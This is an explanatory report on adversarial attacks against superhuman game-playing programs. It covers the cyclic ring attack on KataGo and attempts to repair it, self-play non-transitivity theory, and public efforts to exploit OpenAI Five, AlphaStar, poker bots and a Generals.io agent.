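Every program known to have lost to the cyclic attack probably used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. In a discussion of the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that such a network could evaluate groups by passing simple counts of liberties from stone to stone. This shortcut would be right more than 99.9% of the time, so training would do little to produce a better method. He was more than 70% confident that the main cause of the weakness was convolution combined with a shortage of ring positions in the training data.

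To test whether convolution caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a network in which every part of the board can directly influence every other. They trained it from scratch through self-play for the equivalent of 563 days on a V100 GPU. They estimated that it matched the best humans at 32,768 visits and was slightly better at 65,536. It also won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other in the Flying Dagger, an opening that had troubled early versions of KataGo, because its training had not included the special positions for that opening.

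The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, without having trained against it. After further training, which took 409 days of V100 time, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

Tseng and colleagues showed how specific the error was by setting up a ring position on an 11-by-11 board, with Black winning. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they swapped a single stone, which broke the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. The board was small enough that distance could hardly explain the mistake. With 2,048 visits, the program evaluated the original position correctly.

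This shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Gwern, a writer who had suspected convolution was the cause, conceded the point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work. The cause could still be something broader, either self-play training or deep learning in general. Tseng and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would do better.

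The type of network may still affect how serious the weakness is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They tested both against the original attacker in 720 games, starting from 24 positions that already contained rings. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70% of its games and the mixed one in 24%. The mixed network did much better, but Ju and colleagues did not retrain the attacker, and KataGo had also looked well defended against an attacker that had not been retrained in May 2023. Both networks had learned from a million human games, not from self-play, which makes it harder to blame the weakness on self-play alone.

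### Why the repairs did not carry over

After Tseng and colleagues published their results, Wu said he did not think the differences between the various ring attacks meant much, because there are so many possible ring positions. The ring can be big or small, solid or loosely connected. It may or may not enclose a safe empty space of its own, and the stones trapped inside it may be alive, dead or undecided. Each of these features can change the correct move, and they can occur in any combination.

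Ordinary fights between large groups are as varied as fights involving rings, but self-play produces plenty of them. Rings are rare, and what a network learns from other fights does not seem to transfer to them. On Wu's account, the network has a great many separate flaws. An attacker stumbles on one or two, becomes very good at exploiting them and has no reason to look for the rest, so repairing those leaves the others in place.

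The nine rounds fit this description well. From round to round, the attackers moved the ring towards the centre, changed its size and changed the stones inside it. Humans see these as the same trick, and anyone who can defend against one version can almost certainly defend against the others, but the program had to learn each version more or less separately. Wu's account also explains why seeding had worked for the Flying Dagger. That is a single opening sequence, though a complicated one, so the training had far fewer positions to cover.

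### What the repairs achieved

Tseng and colleagues report the following win rates for the attackers. A dash means they give no clear figure. The last column compares the attacker's total training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, with the program's.

| Program | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
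| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Stalling | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
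| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The repairs helped most clearly when the programs searched deeply. The undefended KataGo had lost 82% of its games even with a million visits per move, whereas the repaired convolutional programs lost between 27% and 56% with 65,536 visits.

Attacks also came to require more compute, but how much more depends on the measure. The original attacker took 2,223 V100 GPU-days to train, and the one that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 in total. Over the same period, KataGo's training compute nearly doubled, so the attacker's compute stayed at about a tenth of KataGo's. (Tseng and colleagues estimate KataGo's training compute to be higher than Wang and colleagues did, which is why the original attack comes to 10% here and not 14%.) Someone who already had the May 2023 attacker could beat the May 2024 network with less than 1% of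 the compute used to train that network.

The transformer's 467% mostly reflects how little training the program had received, rather than much stronger protection. Training the original attacker had already taken about four times as much compute as training the transformer, and adapting the attacker took less compute than the transformer's own training.

None of the programs passed the test of human robustness. An amateur can avoid the ring attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent closes in from outside. The programs also did poorly on inference-compute robustness, since they needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat copies of themselves. But search did work efficiently against the gift and atari attackers.

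However, repairing a program against one known attack took little compute and worked reliably. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggested that training against enough attacks might eventually close the gap. That would require ways to find varied attacks with less compute, or programs that learn more from each one. They also suggest letting a program update itself while an attacker is still learning to beat it. All their attackers had the advantage of training against a program that didn't change. Wu's February 2024 update shows how much this matters, since within a few months it made an attack that had taken 1,098 days of extra training almost useless.

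### KataGo since 2024

No published test covers a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. The May 2024 network is the latest that anyone has attacked systematically, and it was not the strongest design at the time. KataGo's developers began releasing larger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them because their attack software would have needed substantial changes.

In 2026 KataGo's developers made a more fundamental change by releasing networks based on transformers, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. AI Sensei reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed, "with fewer misreads in complicated fights." That is encouraging, but the report describes ordinary games, in which KataGo was already superhuman when it was losing to the ring.

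Shin Jin-seo's match and Ke Jie's remarks in the summer of 2026 also do not show whether the weakness can be repaired, because neither involved a test of the cyclic attack on a current network.

Some form of the attack probably still works. KataGo's developers had been training on rings for almost a year and a half when the May 2024 network lost to a retrained attacker, and Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to think that a transformer alone would remove the weakness. But the current networks are stronger and may have had two more years of training on rings, so the old attacks could well fail, and a new one could be harder to find or to carry out by hand. A proper test would require training an attacker against a current network. The last attacker took 293 days of V100 time beyond the work already done, but each training game would take more computation with larger networks.

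## Why does training against itself leave such weaknesses?

KataGo learned Go by playing against copies of itself. An opponent of equal strength should punish a program's mistakes, so one might expect few of them to survive years of training. Game theory seems to support this, because some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

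Wang and colleagues agree that self-play tends to uncover exploits that are easy to find, and that the program then learns to resist them. But the proofs of convergence assume that each new strategy is a true best response and that the player averages over everything it has learned so far. Real training programs only approximate the first condition, and many ignore the second.

### Rock-paper-scissors

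Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Training starts with an agent that always plays rock. The second learns to beat it by always playing paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Every agent beats its predecessor in every round. After 300 agents, the 299 perfect scores look like steady progress, but the latest agent still plays only one shape and loses a point a round to anyone who knows which. Its exploitability is 1, the same as the first agent's, and it loses every round to the agent from two steps earlier. Google DeepMind describes this as an agent "chasing its tail".

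Fictitious play breaks the cycle by training each new agent against a mixture of all the earlier ones. The best reply to the first rock is paper. Paper is also the best reply to the resulting mixture of half rock and half paper, but it gains only half a point a round. If the learner switches shape whenever two replies are equally good, the first ten agents consist of four rocks, three papers and three scissors. An opponent who knows these proportions does best with paper, which beats four of the ten and loses to three, for a gain of 0.1 points a round. After 100 agents, the gain is 0.01.

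Only the mixture of agents becomes safe from exploitation. Each agent still plays a single shape, so a developer who released only the newest one would have gained nothing.

### Does skill become transitive at the top?

Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player would not need to randomise. Whether self-play goes round in circles therefore depends on how common cycles are among the strategies that a program learns. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that the results of any such game split into two parts:

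result(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*) + *c*(*v*, *w*)

Here *f* gives each agent a rating, and the difference between two ratings is the transitive part. The cyclic part, *c*, averages to zero for every agent, so an agent's cyclic gains against some opponents exactly balance its cyclic losses to others. Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its latest predecessor will also beat all the earlier ones. That follows if *c* is zero but can fail otherwise.

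The two AlphaGo versions and Zen, which beat one another in a cycle, are a convenient example. The table gives each result as the win rate minus ½, so a 70% win rate becomes +0.20.

| Pairing | Result | Part due to ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | +0.20 | −0.07 | +0.27 |
| Policy version against Zen | +0.50 | +0.23 | +0.27 |
| Zen against value version | +0.10 | −0.17 | +0.27 |

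The cyclic part is the larger one in every pairing, but without Zen, the value version would have looked like the better program. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems outclassed may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. KataGo's record looked just as orderly until someone trained an opponent to beat it.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, gave a reason to worry less about strong programs. They argued that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, among players who are trying to lose, and wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another. It narrows again near perfect play, because the result there depends mostly on skill.

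Go provably contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies of intermediate skill, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, players use their stones on half the board to signal who they are, and then one of them loses on purpose according to a prearranged list. The rules allow this, though nobody plays this way.

The evidence that the top is narrow comes from samples. Czarnecki and colleagues found the expected shape in several real games, usually by pitting about 1,000 search programs with different settings against one another. For Go, they used a 3-by-3 board. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in human games from two online servers. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most cycles at middle ratings.

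If this picture is right, self-play should work best for the strongest programs. To be sure of improving, a learner needs many different training partners in the wide part of the spinning top but only a few near the tip.

The Go result is hard to fit into the spinning-top model. Wang and colleagues observe that contests involving a program as good as KataGo should be mostly transitive, yet their attacker beat KataGo and lost to amateurs, who would lose to KataGo. In the simplest version of the model, every strategy beats all those in the layers below it. Strategies in a cycle must then share a layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as an amateur. So either KataGo is still far below the narrow tip, despite being stronger than any human in ordinary play, or the model does not describe opponents like the attacker.

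Both could be true, but the samples clearly left such opponents out. They consisted mainly of people trying to win and general-purpose search programs, and hardly any had trained to beat one particular opponent. Such samples can show that cycles are rare among ordinary strong players, but they can't rule out an opponent that specialises in beating one of them. Czarnecki and colleagues also conceded that a learning algorithm may settle on highly exploitable strategies, so cycles may be a bigger problem for algorithms than for humans.

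### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

A network learns from the positions that occur in its training games. David Wu estimates that large rings in real danger of capture arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. A notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. Mistakes in such positions add almost nothing to a network's average error, so training does little to correct them.

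Self-play probably makes the shortage worse, because both players use the same network and so have the same blind spot. If the network rates a ring as safe, its owner doesn't defend it, and the opponent doesn't try to surround it because the network rates that long job as a waste of moves. The ring survives, which seems to confirm that it was safe. Tseng and colleagues likewise suspect that playing a single opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration.

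However, networks trained on human games also lost to the cyclic attack, so self-play cannot be the whole explanation. Good human players seldom create these positions either, so the shortage of examples may matter more than who played the games.

One remedy is to start some training games from positions that normal play would not reach, as KataGo's developers did with rings. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) studies this approach in games with hidden information. With a fixed amount of computation, the approach achieved low exploitability in games that are hard to explore, but it could also distort the strategy that the program learned. In poker, for example, the right bet depends on how likely the opponent is to hold each hand, and artificial starting positions can change those odds. The paper presents a way to reduce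 this distortion, which should not arise in Go because nothing is hidden. But someone still has to know which positions to supply in Go, and nobody knew that before the attack.

### Trees and rings

The shortage of examples explains why the error persisted, but not why KataGo made this particular error. Wu's idea that a convolutional network passes liberty counts from stone to stone suggests a reason. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour, it passes a count of four to the west. In each layer of the network, a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours, so a count needs dozens of layers to cross a long group.

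This works if the group is shaped like a tree, with branches that never rejoin, because the count of each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. On a ring, the totals can pass all the way round and be added again. A ring with eight liberties might appear to have 16, then 24, and so look very safe when it is close to capture. Small rings cause no trouble, since a few layers can cover the whole shape and small rings are common in ordinary games.

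Wu found that the misjudgement consistently disappeared when he edited a position to cut the ring, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues found a related pattern inside the network when they compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The network's activity was fairly similar in layer 25 but differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. Training on ring positions had changed the network's activity in the same places.

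An early objection to the hypothesis was that KataGo correctly solves other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu answered that this supports the hypothesis, because KataGo fails only when a large ring is present. A more serious difficulty is that the transformer built by Tseng and colleagues also misjudged rings, although it does not need to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour.

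The evidence still fits a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which networks learn a simple rule that works for nearly every group but fails on rings. None of these experiments shows what the networks count, so double counting is a plausible but unconfirmed mechanism for KataGo.

### Why search does not correct the error

A program that searches far enough ahead will find the capture, but KataGo's search relies on its network's estimates. If the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in every line that ends before the capture, then a move that saves the ring looks no better than one that ignores it. The search finds no evidence against the estimate until it reaches the capture or comes very close to it.

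Wang and colleagues measured how much search this takes. They chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an early version of the attacker, each taken from the last point at which KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, the number it had used in those games, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

After further training, the attacker beat KataGo at 10 million visits by setting longer traps. In a sample of 25 of these wins, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in games against a KataGo that searched less. If each turn offers ten plausible moves, two extra moves multiply the number of possible lines by a hundred.

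Finally, the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits on each, about a hundred times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

### Training against varied or hostile opponents

Developers can train a program against opponents that look for its weaknesses, rather than relying on copies of the program to find them by chance. Google DeepMind did this for AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, after finding that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. It created a league in which main agents tried to beat everyone, while exploiters tried to expose the main agents' flaws, even if that made the exploiters worse against other opponents. The company compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise against a particular strategy.

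The league's agents began by imitating human StarCraft games, which already made them better than 84% of active players, and later training kept drawing them back towards human strategies. Google DeepMind thought the agents would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies otherwise. But this reliance on human play also means that the exploiters may have searched mostly among the kinds of play that humans use.

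Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a more general population method. It keeps a collection of agents, calculates an equilibrium mixture of them, trains a new agent to beat that mixture and adds it to the collection. Balduzzi and colleagues developed a version that produces specialists with different strengths by having agents concentrate on opponents they already do well against. In two highly cyclic games about dividing limited resources, this version did better than standard PSRO, and both did far better than self-play.

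According to Czarnecki and colleagues, this sort of training works only if the population is large enough to cover the cycles at its own level. Nobody can calculate that size for Go without searching the whole game. Tseng and colleagues suggested trying two methods on Go, PSRO and the one behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, but they tested neither.

Hostile training is harder to use in cooperative games, because an adversary that gains when its partner scores badly can refuse to help, which teaches the partner nothing. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, require the adversary's strategy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. They enforce this by training the adversary only to score well with a separate partner, called a manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the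 habits the adversary learns will work badly with the original partner.

The researchers used this method to attack an agent that had learned the cooking game Overcooked through self-play. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversary. It had come to rely on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen. The adversary moved counterclockwise, which is sensible in itself, and the two blocked each other.

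Training with the method can also make agents more robust. In a coin-collecting game, a self-play agent's score fell from 0.98 to 0.16 under the more damaging of two such attacks, while an agent trained with one version of the method fell only from 0.93 to 0.84. An agent trained with another version did much worse, falling from 0.98 to 0.25. Lauffer and colleagues note that in zero-sum games the method is the same as ordinary adversarial training, so it provides no new defence for Go.

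### How much exploitability remains

Self-play can reduce exploitability substantially without eliminating it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play. The researchers froze Solly at different stages of training and trained attackers against each version. The attackers won about 1.0 units a round against a barely trained Solly and about 0.25 against later versions. These figures are lower bounds on how much each version could lose to the best possible attacker.

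Training against a population is not always better than simpler methods. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, calculated exact exploitability in five large games with hidden information. Over 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play or on a growing population did no better than generic policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's play directly towards higher rewards. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an improved policy-gradient method that was more than 15% less exploitable than its rivals. Some developers still use the simplest form of self-play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that trained only against its current self.

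The clearest comparison that includes a league comes from the fighting game Street Fighter II. Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports the experiments, which first appeared in 2024. The researchers trained agents by several methods, froze the highest-rated agent from each and trained an exploiter against it. Against a perfect strategy, the exploiter would win no more than about half the games. Each cell gives the result for an agent on the left of the screen, then for one on the right.

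| Training method | Steps, in millions | Best Elo rating | Games won by the exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game's built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two independent learners | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two learners at different speeds | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
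| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

On the left side, the league's best agent was rated 600 points above the best independent learner, which means it should win about 97% of their games by Elo's formula. But the exploiters won 94% of games against the league's agent and 96% against the independent learner, a difference well within the variation between training runs. So the league produced a much stronger player that was about as easy to exploit. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

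These agents were far from superhuman, and the game's built-in opponent could beat most of them. A league with AlphaStar's resources might have removed more weaknesses. But Ding measured exploitability after training, and a new exploiter could evidently still find weaknesses that the league's own exploiters had missed.

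## What happened when other game programs met determined humans?

Programs for games other than Go have also beaten champions and then faced people trying to find their weaknesses. OpenAI opened two programs for the video game Dota 2 to the public, and StarCraft players looked for flaws in AlphaStar. In poker, researchers wrote a simple program to do the attacking. The results varied widely. Visitors to a tournament found ways to beat one program within days, while the best players of another game, Generals.io, lost to a program for months without visibly catching up.

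### Dota 2, one against one

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and streams of computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march from each base towards the enemy's. People also play shorter one-against-one games, which a player can win by killing the enemy hero twice or destroying a defensive tower.

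In August 2017 OpenAI announced that self-play had made its one-against-one Dota 2 program superhuman. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the program beat six current or former professionals between 7 and 11 August, winning 26 of 27 games. It played under standard tournament rules and acted about as often as a human does, though its developers chose which items it would buy.

The program lost one game to a professional called Pajkatt, who bought a healing item called a magic wand much earlier than usual. The program was normally good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. Pajkatt lured it into attacking and then healed. OpenAI added the wand to the program's training and kept improving the program all week. On 10 August it beat Sumail, a leading one-against-one player, 6–0. Sumail called it unbeatable, but then won two of three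 games against the previous day's version.

OpenAI also let people at the tournament play the program. They played more than 1,000 games, trying to win by any means possible, and three methods worked.

Some players lured the creeps away by approaching them just as they appeared, until dozens were following the player around the map. The program's tower gradually wore down and fell, presumably because few creeps were left to protect it. Other players bought two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, that made their hero much faster than the program's at the start. This gave them a quick kill, after which they needed only one more. A few players outplayed the program more than they exploited it, hitting it three to five times in quick succession with a damaging spell at the very beginning of the game. This took great skill, and these players had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, when more than half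 of all players were below 3,000.

OpenAI expected that it could fix these weaknesses as it had fixed the one Pajkatt found, but it was already working on the team game. In 2019 the company wrote that it had known clever strategies would beat the one-on-one program.

### Dota 2, five against five

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI (2019) called it the first AI to beat the world champions in an esport. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) described its performance as superhuman.

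The match used a reduced version of the game. Teams chose from 17 heroes instead of 117 and could not use items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules decided what the program bought. The program received all the visible information as data at every step, whereas humans have to click around the map to find it. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds.

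OG was also no longer the best team. Alex Irpan, who writes a blog about AI, noted that one ranking placed it eleventh. He did not think this mattered, because OpenAI Five had also beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private.

Later that month OpenAI let anyone play the program for a little over three days to find out whether people could exploit it or reliably beat it. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains that the program did not learn during this event, the Arena, so teams could repeat whatever had worked. According to Vice's *‘We Will Win:’ OpenAI’s ‘Dota 2’ Team Is Crushing Humans Online*, players used Reddit and the chat service Discord to share what they had noticed. One of them, Niklas Högström, encouraged the others by pointing out that the bots "are not learning, but we humans are."

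Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to beat OpenAI Five in its public Dota 2 matches, after 459 games and just over six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. By the end, OpenAI Five had played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost the other 42 to 29 teams.

However, 3,140 of the program's wins were games humans abandoned. It lost 42 of the 4,117 games that people played to the end, or about 1%. People mostly gave up when they were losing, and some left as soon as they saw which heroes each side had. If everyone had played on, the program would probably have lost between 0.6% and 1% of its games.

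One team beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot ten times, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), and WIN.gg reports a ten-game winning streak. A team with a 1% chance in each game would almost never win ten in a row, so this one had evidently found an approach that worked. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Vice that the winning teams exploited every weakness they could find, including some in the hand-written parts of the program. They built up resources slowly and never fought on even terms.

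Brockman concluded that nobody had found the sort of "easy-to-execute exploits" that work against hand-programmed bots, and the results support this. If a simple trick had spread through the forums, weaker teams should have started winning as the weekend went on. But the 115 players who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, according to GamesBeat. The program had lost 9 of its first 1,932 games (0.5%) when Vice reported on the event, and it lost 33 of the remaining 5,325 (0.6%). The team with ten wins could account for the entire increase.

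But the Arena lasted only a long weekend, and the average team played only two or three games. By comparison, people had used KataGo for about three years without discovering the ring. Nobody in the Arena had a copy of the program to train an attacker against, and the public could not keep looking for weaknesses afterwards because OpenAI retired it from competition. The program was also far from perfect, since a second version that OpenAI trained from scratch in two months won more than 98% of its games against the one that had beaten OG. So Brockman was probably right about what people could find in a few days, but the Arena provides little evidence of what a trained attacker would have found.

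### StarCraft II

AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's StarCraft II program, beat two professionals 5–0 each in private matches in December 2018. In January 2019 the company announced it as the first AI to defeat a top professional. The stronger player, MaNa, was among the ten best players of Protoss, one of the game's three races. The other, TLO, usually played a different race.

All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. AlphaStar could see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera and sees one screen at a time. The professionals also faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game, so neither could use what he had learned about one version in a rematch.

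In its announcement, Google DeepMind credited the wins to better decisions and reported that AlphaStar had averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Many observers still complained that it had won through speed. Rick Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, studied the recorded games and found the averages misleading. MaNa's fastest bursts came early on, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's came during battles, when each action mattered.

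Korzekwa compared these bursts with 15 recorded games between professionals. In combat, the professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute over five seconds, and none clearly exceeded 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds six times, with perfect accuracy, and it never beat MaNa without a burst of almost 500. Korzekwa judged the advantage large enough to have substantially influenced the match. Five days after its announcement, Google DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's effective bursts were sometimes faster than either player's.

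MaNa won a live game on the day of the announcement against a new version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera. This made AlphaStar's record 10–1. According to the games magazine The Escapist, AlphaStar was marching a huge army towards MaNa's base when he flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base. They could not have done serious damage, but AlphaStar turned its whole army round to deal with them. MaNa kept up this harassment and gained time. He then won with careful scouting and a powerful army of Immortals, a heavy Protoss unit, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the gaming site TL.net.

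Korzekwa thought the new version had more likely lost because of the camera and a lack of training than because MaNa had found a weakness that all the versions shared. It had trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that had beaten MaNa in December. Earlier versions with about that much training had lost 94% of their games against the December ones. But Korzekwa could not rule out a shared weakness, and one game is not enough to settle the question.

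That summer AlphaStar played on the public server under stricter limits on its speed. It used a camera view and played all three races on several maps. The company hid AlphaStar's identity, and only players who had opted in could face it. The final version won 61 of 90 games, mostly against highly ranked players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. These games put it above 99.8% of ranked players, but it could not beat the best in the world.

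In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (2019), Irpan conceded that a July forecast that AlphaStar would beat everyone it played anonymously had been "decidedly wrong." Players who thought they had met AlphaStar shared recordings in which it walled itself into its own base, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks and kept using failing tactics. Korzekwa thought these mistakes resembled the one MaNa had exploited. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher quoted by Scientific American, said AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

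Google DeepMind's published claim had become more modest by then. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues claimed that AlphaStar had reached the highest league of human players, not that it was better than all of them. Nothing since has refuted this claim, whereas the earlier suggestion that AlphaStar could outthink top professionals lasted less than a year.

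### Poker

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two hidden cards and can bet any number of chips. The two-player version has more than 10^160 decision points, so nobody can calculate a program's exploitability exactly. For a long time, researchers could only rank programs by playing them against one another.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a simple attacker called local best response. The attacker must be able to query how the program would act with any hand. Before the betting starts, it treats every hand the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of hands with which the program would often act that way and lower the probability of the others.

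The attacker then chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, on the simplifying assumption that nobody will bet again. Suppose there is no bet to match and the attacker is considering a bet of *a* chips into a pot of *P*. Its expected winnings are:

*fP* + (1 − *f*) × [*w*(*P* + *a*) − (1 − *w*)*a*]

Here *f* is the probability that the program folds, which gives the attacker the pot, and *w* is the attacker's chance of having the better hand if the program stays in. With 10 chips in the pot and a 40% chance of winning, checking (making no bet) is worth 4 chips. Suppose the program folds to a bet of 10 half the time and the attacker wins 30% of the remaining hands. Then the bet is worth 5 + ½ × (6 − 7) = 4.5 chips, so the attacker bets.

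This method ignores everything beyond the next action, so its average winnings are a lower bound on what a true best response would win. Lisý and Bowling used it on four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives the attacker's average winnings per hand in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets.

| Program | Attacker could only call or fold | Attacker's best result |
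|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 4.79 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Act1 2016 | 0.41 | 3.30 |

Against their toughest opponent, all four programs lost far more than the 0.75 big blinds per hand they would have lost by immediately folding every hand.

The 2016 competition results had not shown how exploitable these programs were. Slumbot came second, losing to the winner by about 0.012 big blinds a hand, and Act1 came third, although it was less exploitable than Slumbot. The simple attacker won more than 300 times as much per hand from Slumbot as the competition winner did. Lisý and Bowling could not test the winner, but they expected it to be highly exploitable too.

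They traced most of the weakness to the way the programs grouped similar hands to make the calculations manageable. This left the programs unable to tell some good hands from worse ones. A fifth program distinguished every hand but had learned only a few bet sizes. When the attacker used only those sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds a hand, although a true best response would have won 0.09. When the attacker could use other sizes, it won 2.4 big blinds a hand. Someone who had tested only the sizes the program had learned might have concluded that it was safe.

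These programs had competed against other programs, so the results did not refute a claim of superhuman play. The best-known claims in poker came soon afterwards and are based on games against people, played by two programs that Lisý and Bowling did not test. Libratus beat four leading professionals at the two-player game over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables over 10,000 hands in 2019.

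The evidence for Libratus is stronger than for Pluribus, because luck has a large effect in poker and Libratus played 12 times as many hands. Its opponents also had almost three weeks to look for weaknesses. But Libratus changed during the match, working out replies overnight to bet sizes the professionals had been using against it. Exploitability in the usual sense is not well defined for Pluribus, because a six-player game has no single value to measure it against. Both programs performed excellently on average against strong humans, but the small gap between Slumbot and the winner in 2016 had also looked like a sign of sound play. This concern does not apply to limit hold'em, a much smaller game that researchers have essentially solved.

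### Generals.io

Lisý later helped build a program for Generals.io, an online strategy game with several thousand active players. Two players gather armies on a grid that is mostly hidden from them and try to capture each other's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports that the program played on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026 and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It won about 70% of its games against people in the highest rating band.

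The conditions were fairly even. The program ran on a laptop and made one move every half second, the same rate as every other player. It played openly under two account names, one of which, L_7d_gae90_30k_ema, was unlikely to be mistaken for a person's. It was not updated during the games, so opponents faced the same version throughout and could have learned from their defeats.

There is little sign that opponents learned to beat the program. The ladder measures players in stars, and the program's average lead over the next-best account grew from 6.2 stars in the first five weeks to 14.8 in the last five. Stars are an imperfect measure, partly because they rise as a player completes more games, but the gap should have narrowed if opponents were learning.

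The results of two players are a better test. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, lost 184 of 249 games against the program in those two months. Another leading player, shimatetsu, lost 25 of 42. The two played the same version 15 more times between June and September and lost 12. Their combined win rate fell from 28% to 20%, but 15 games are too few to show a real change.

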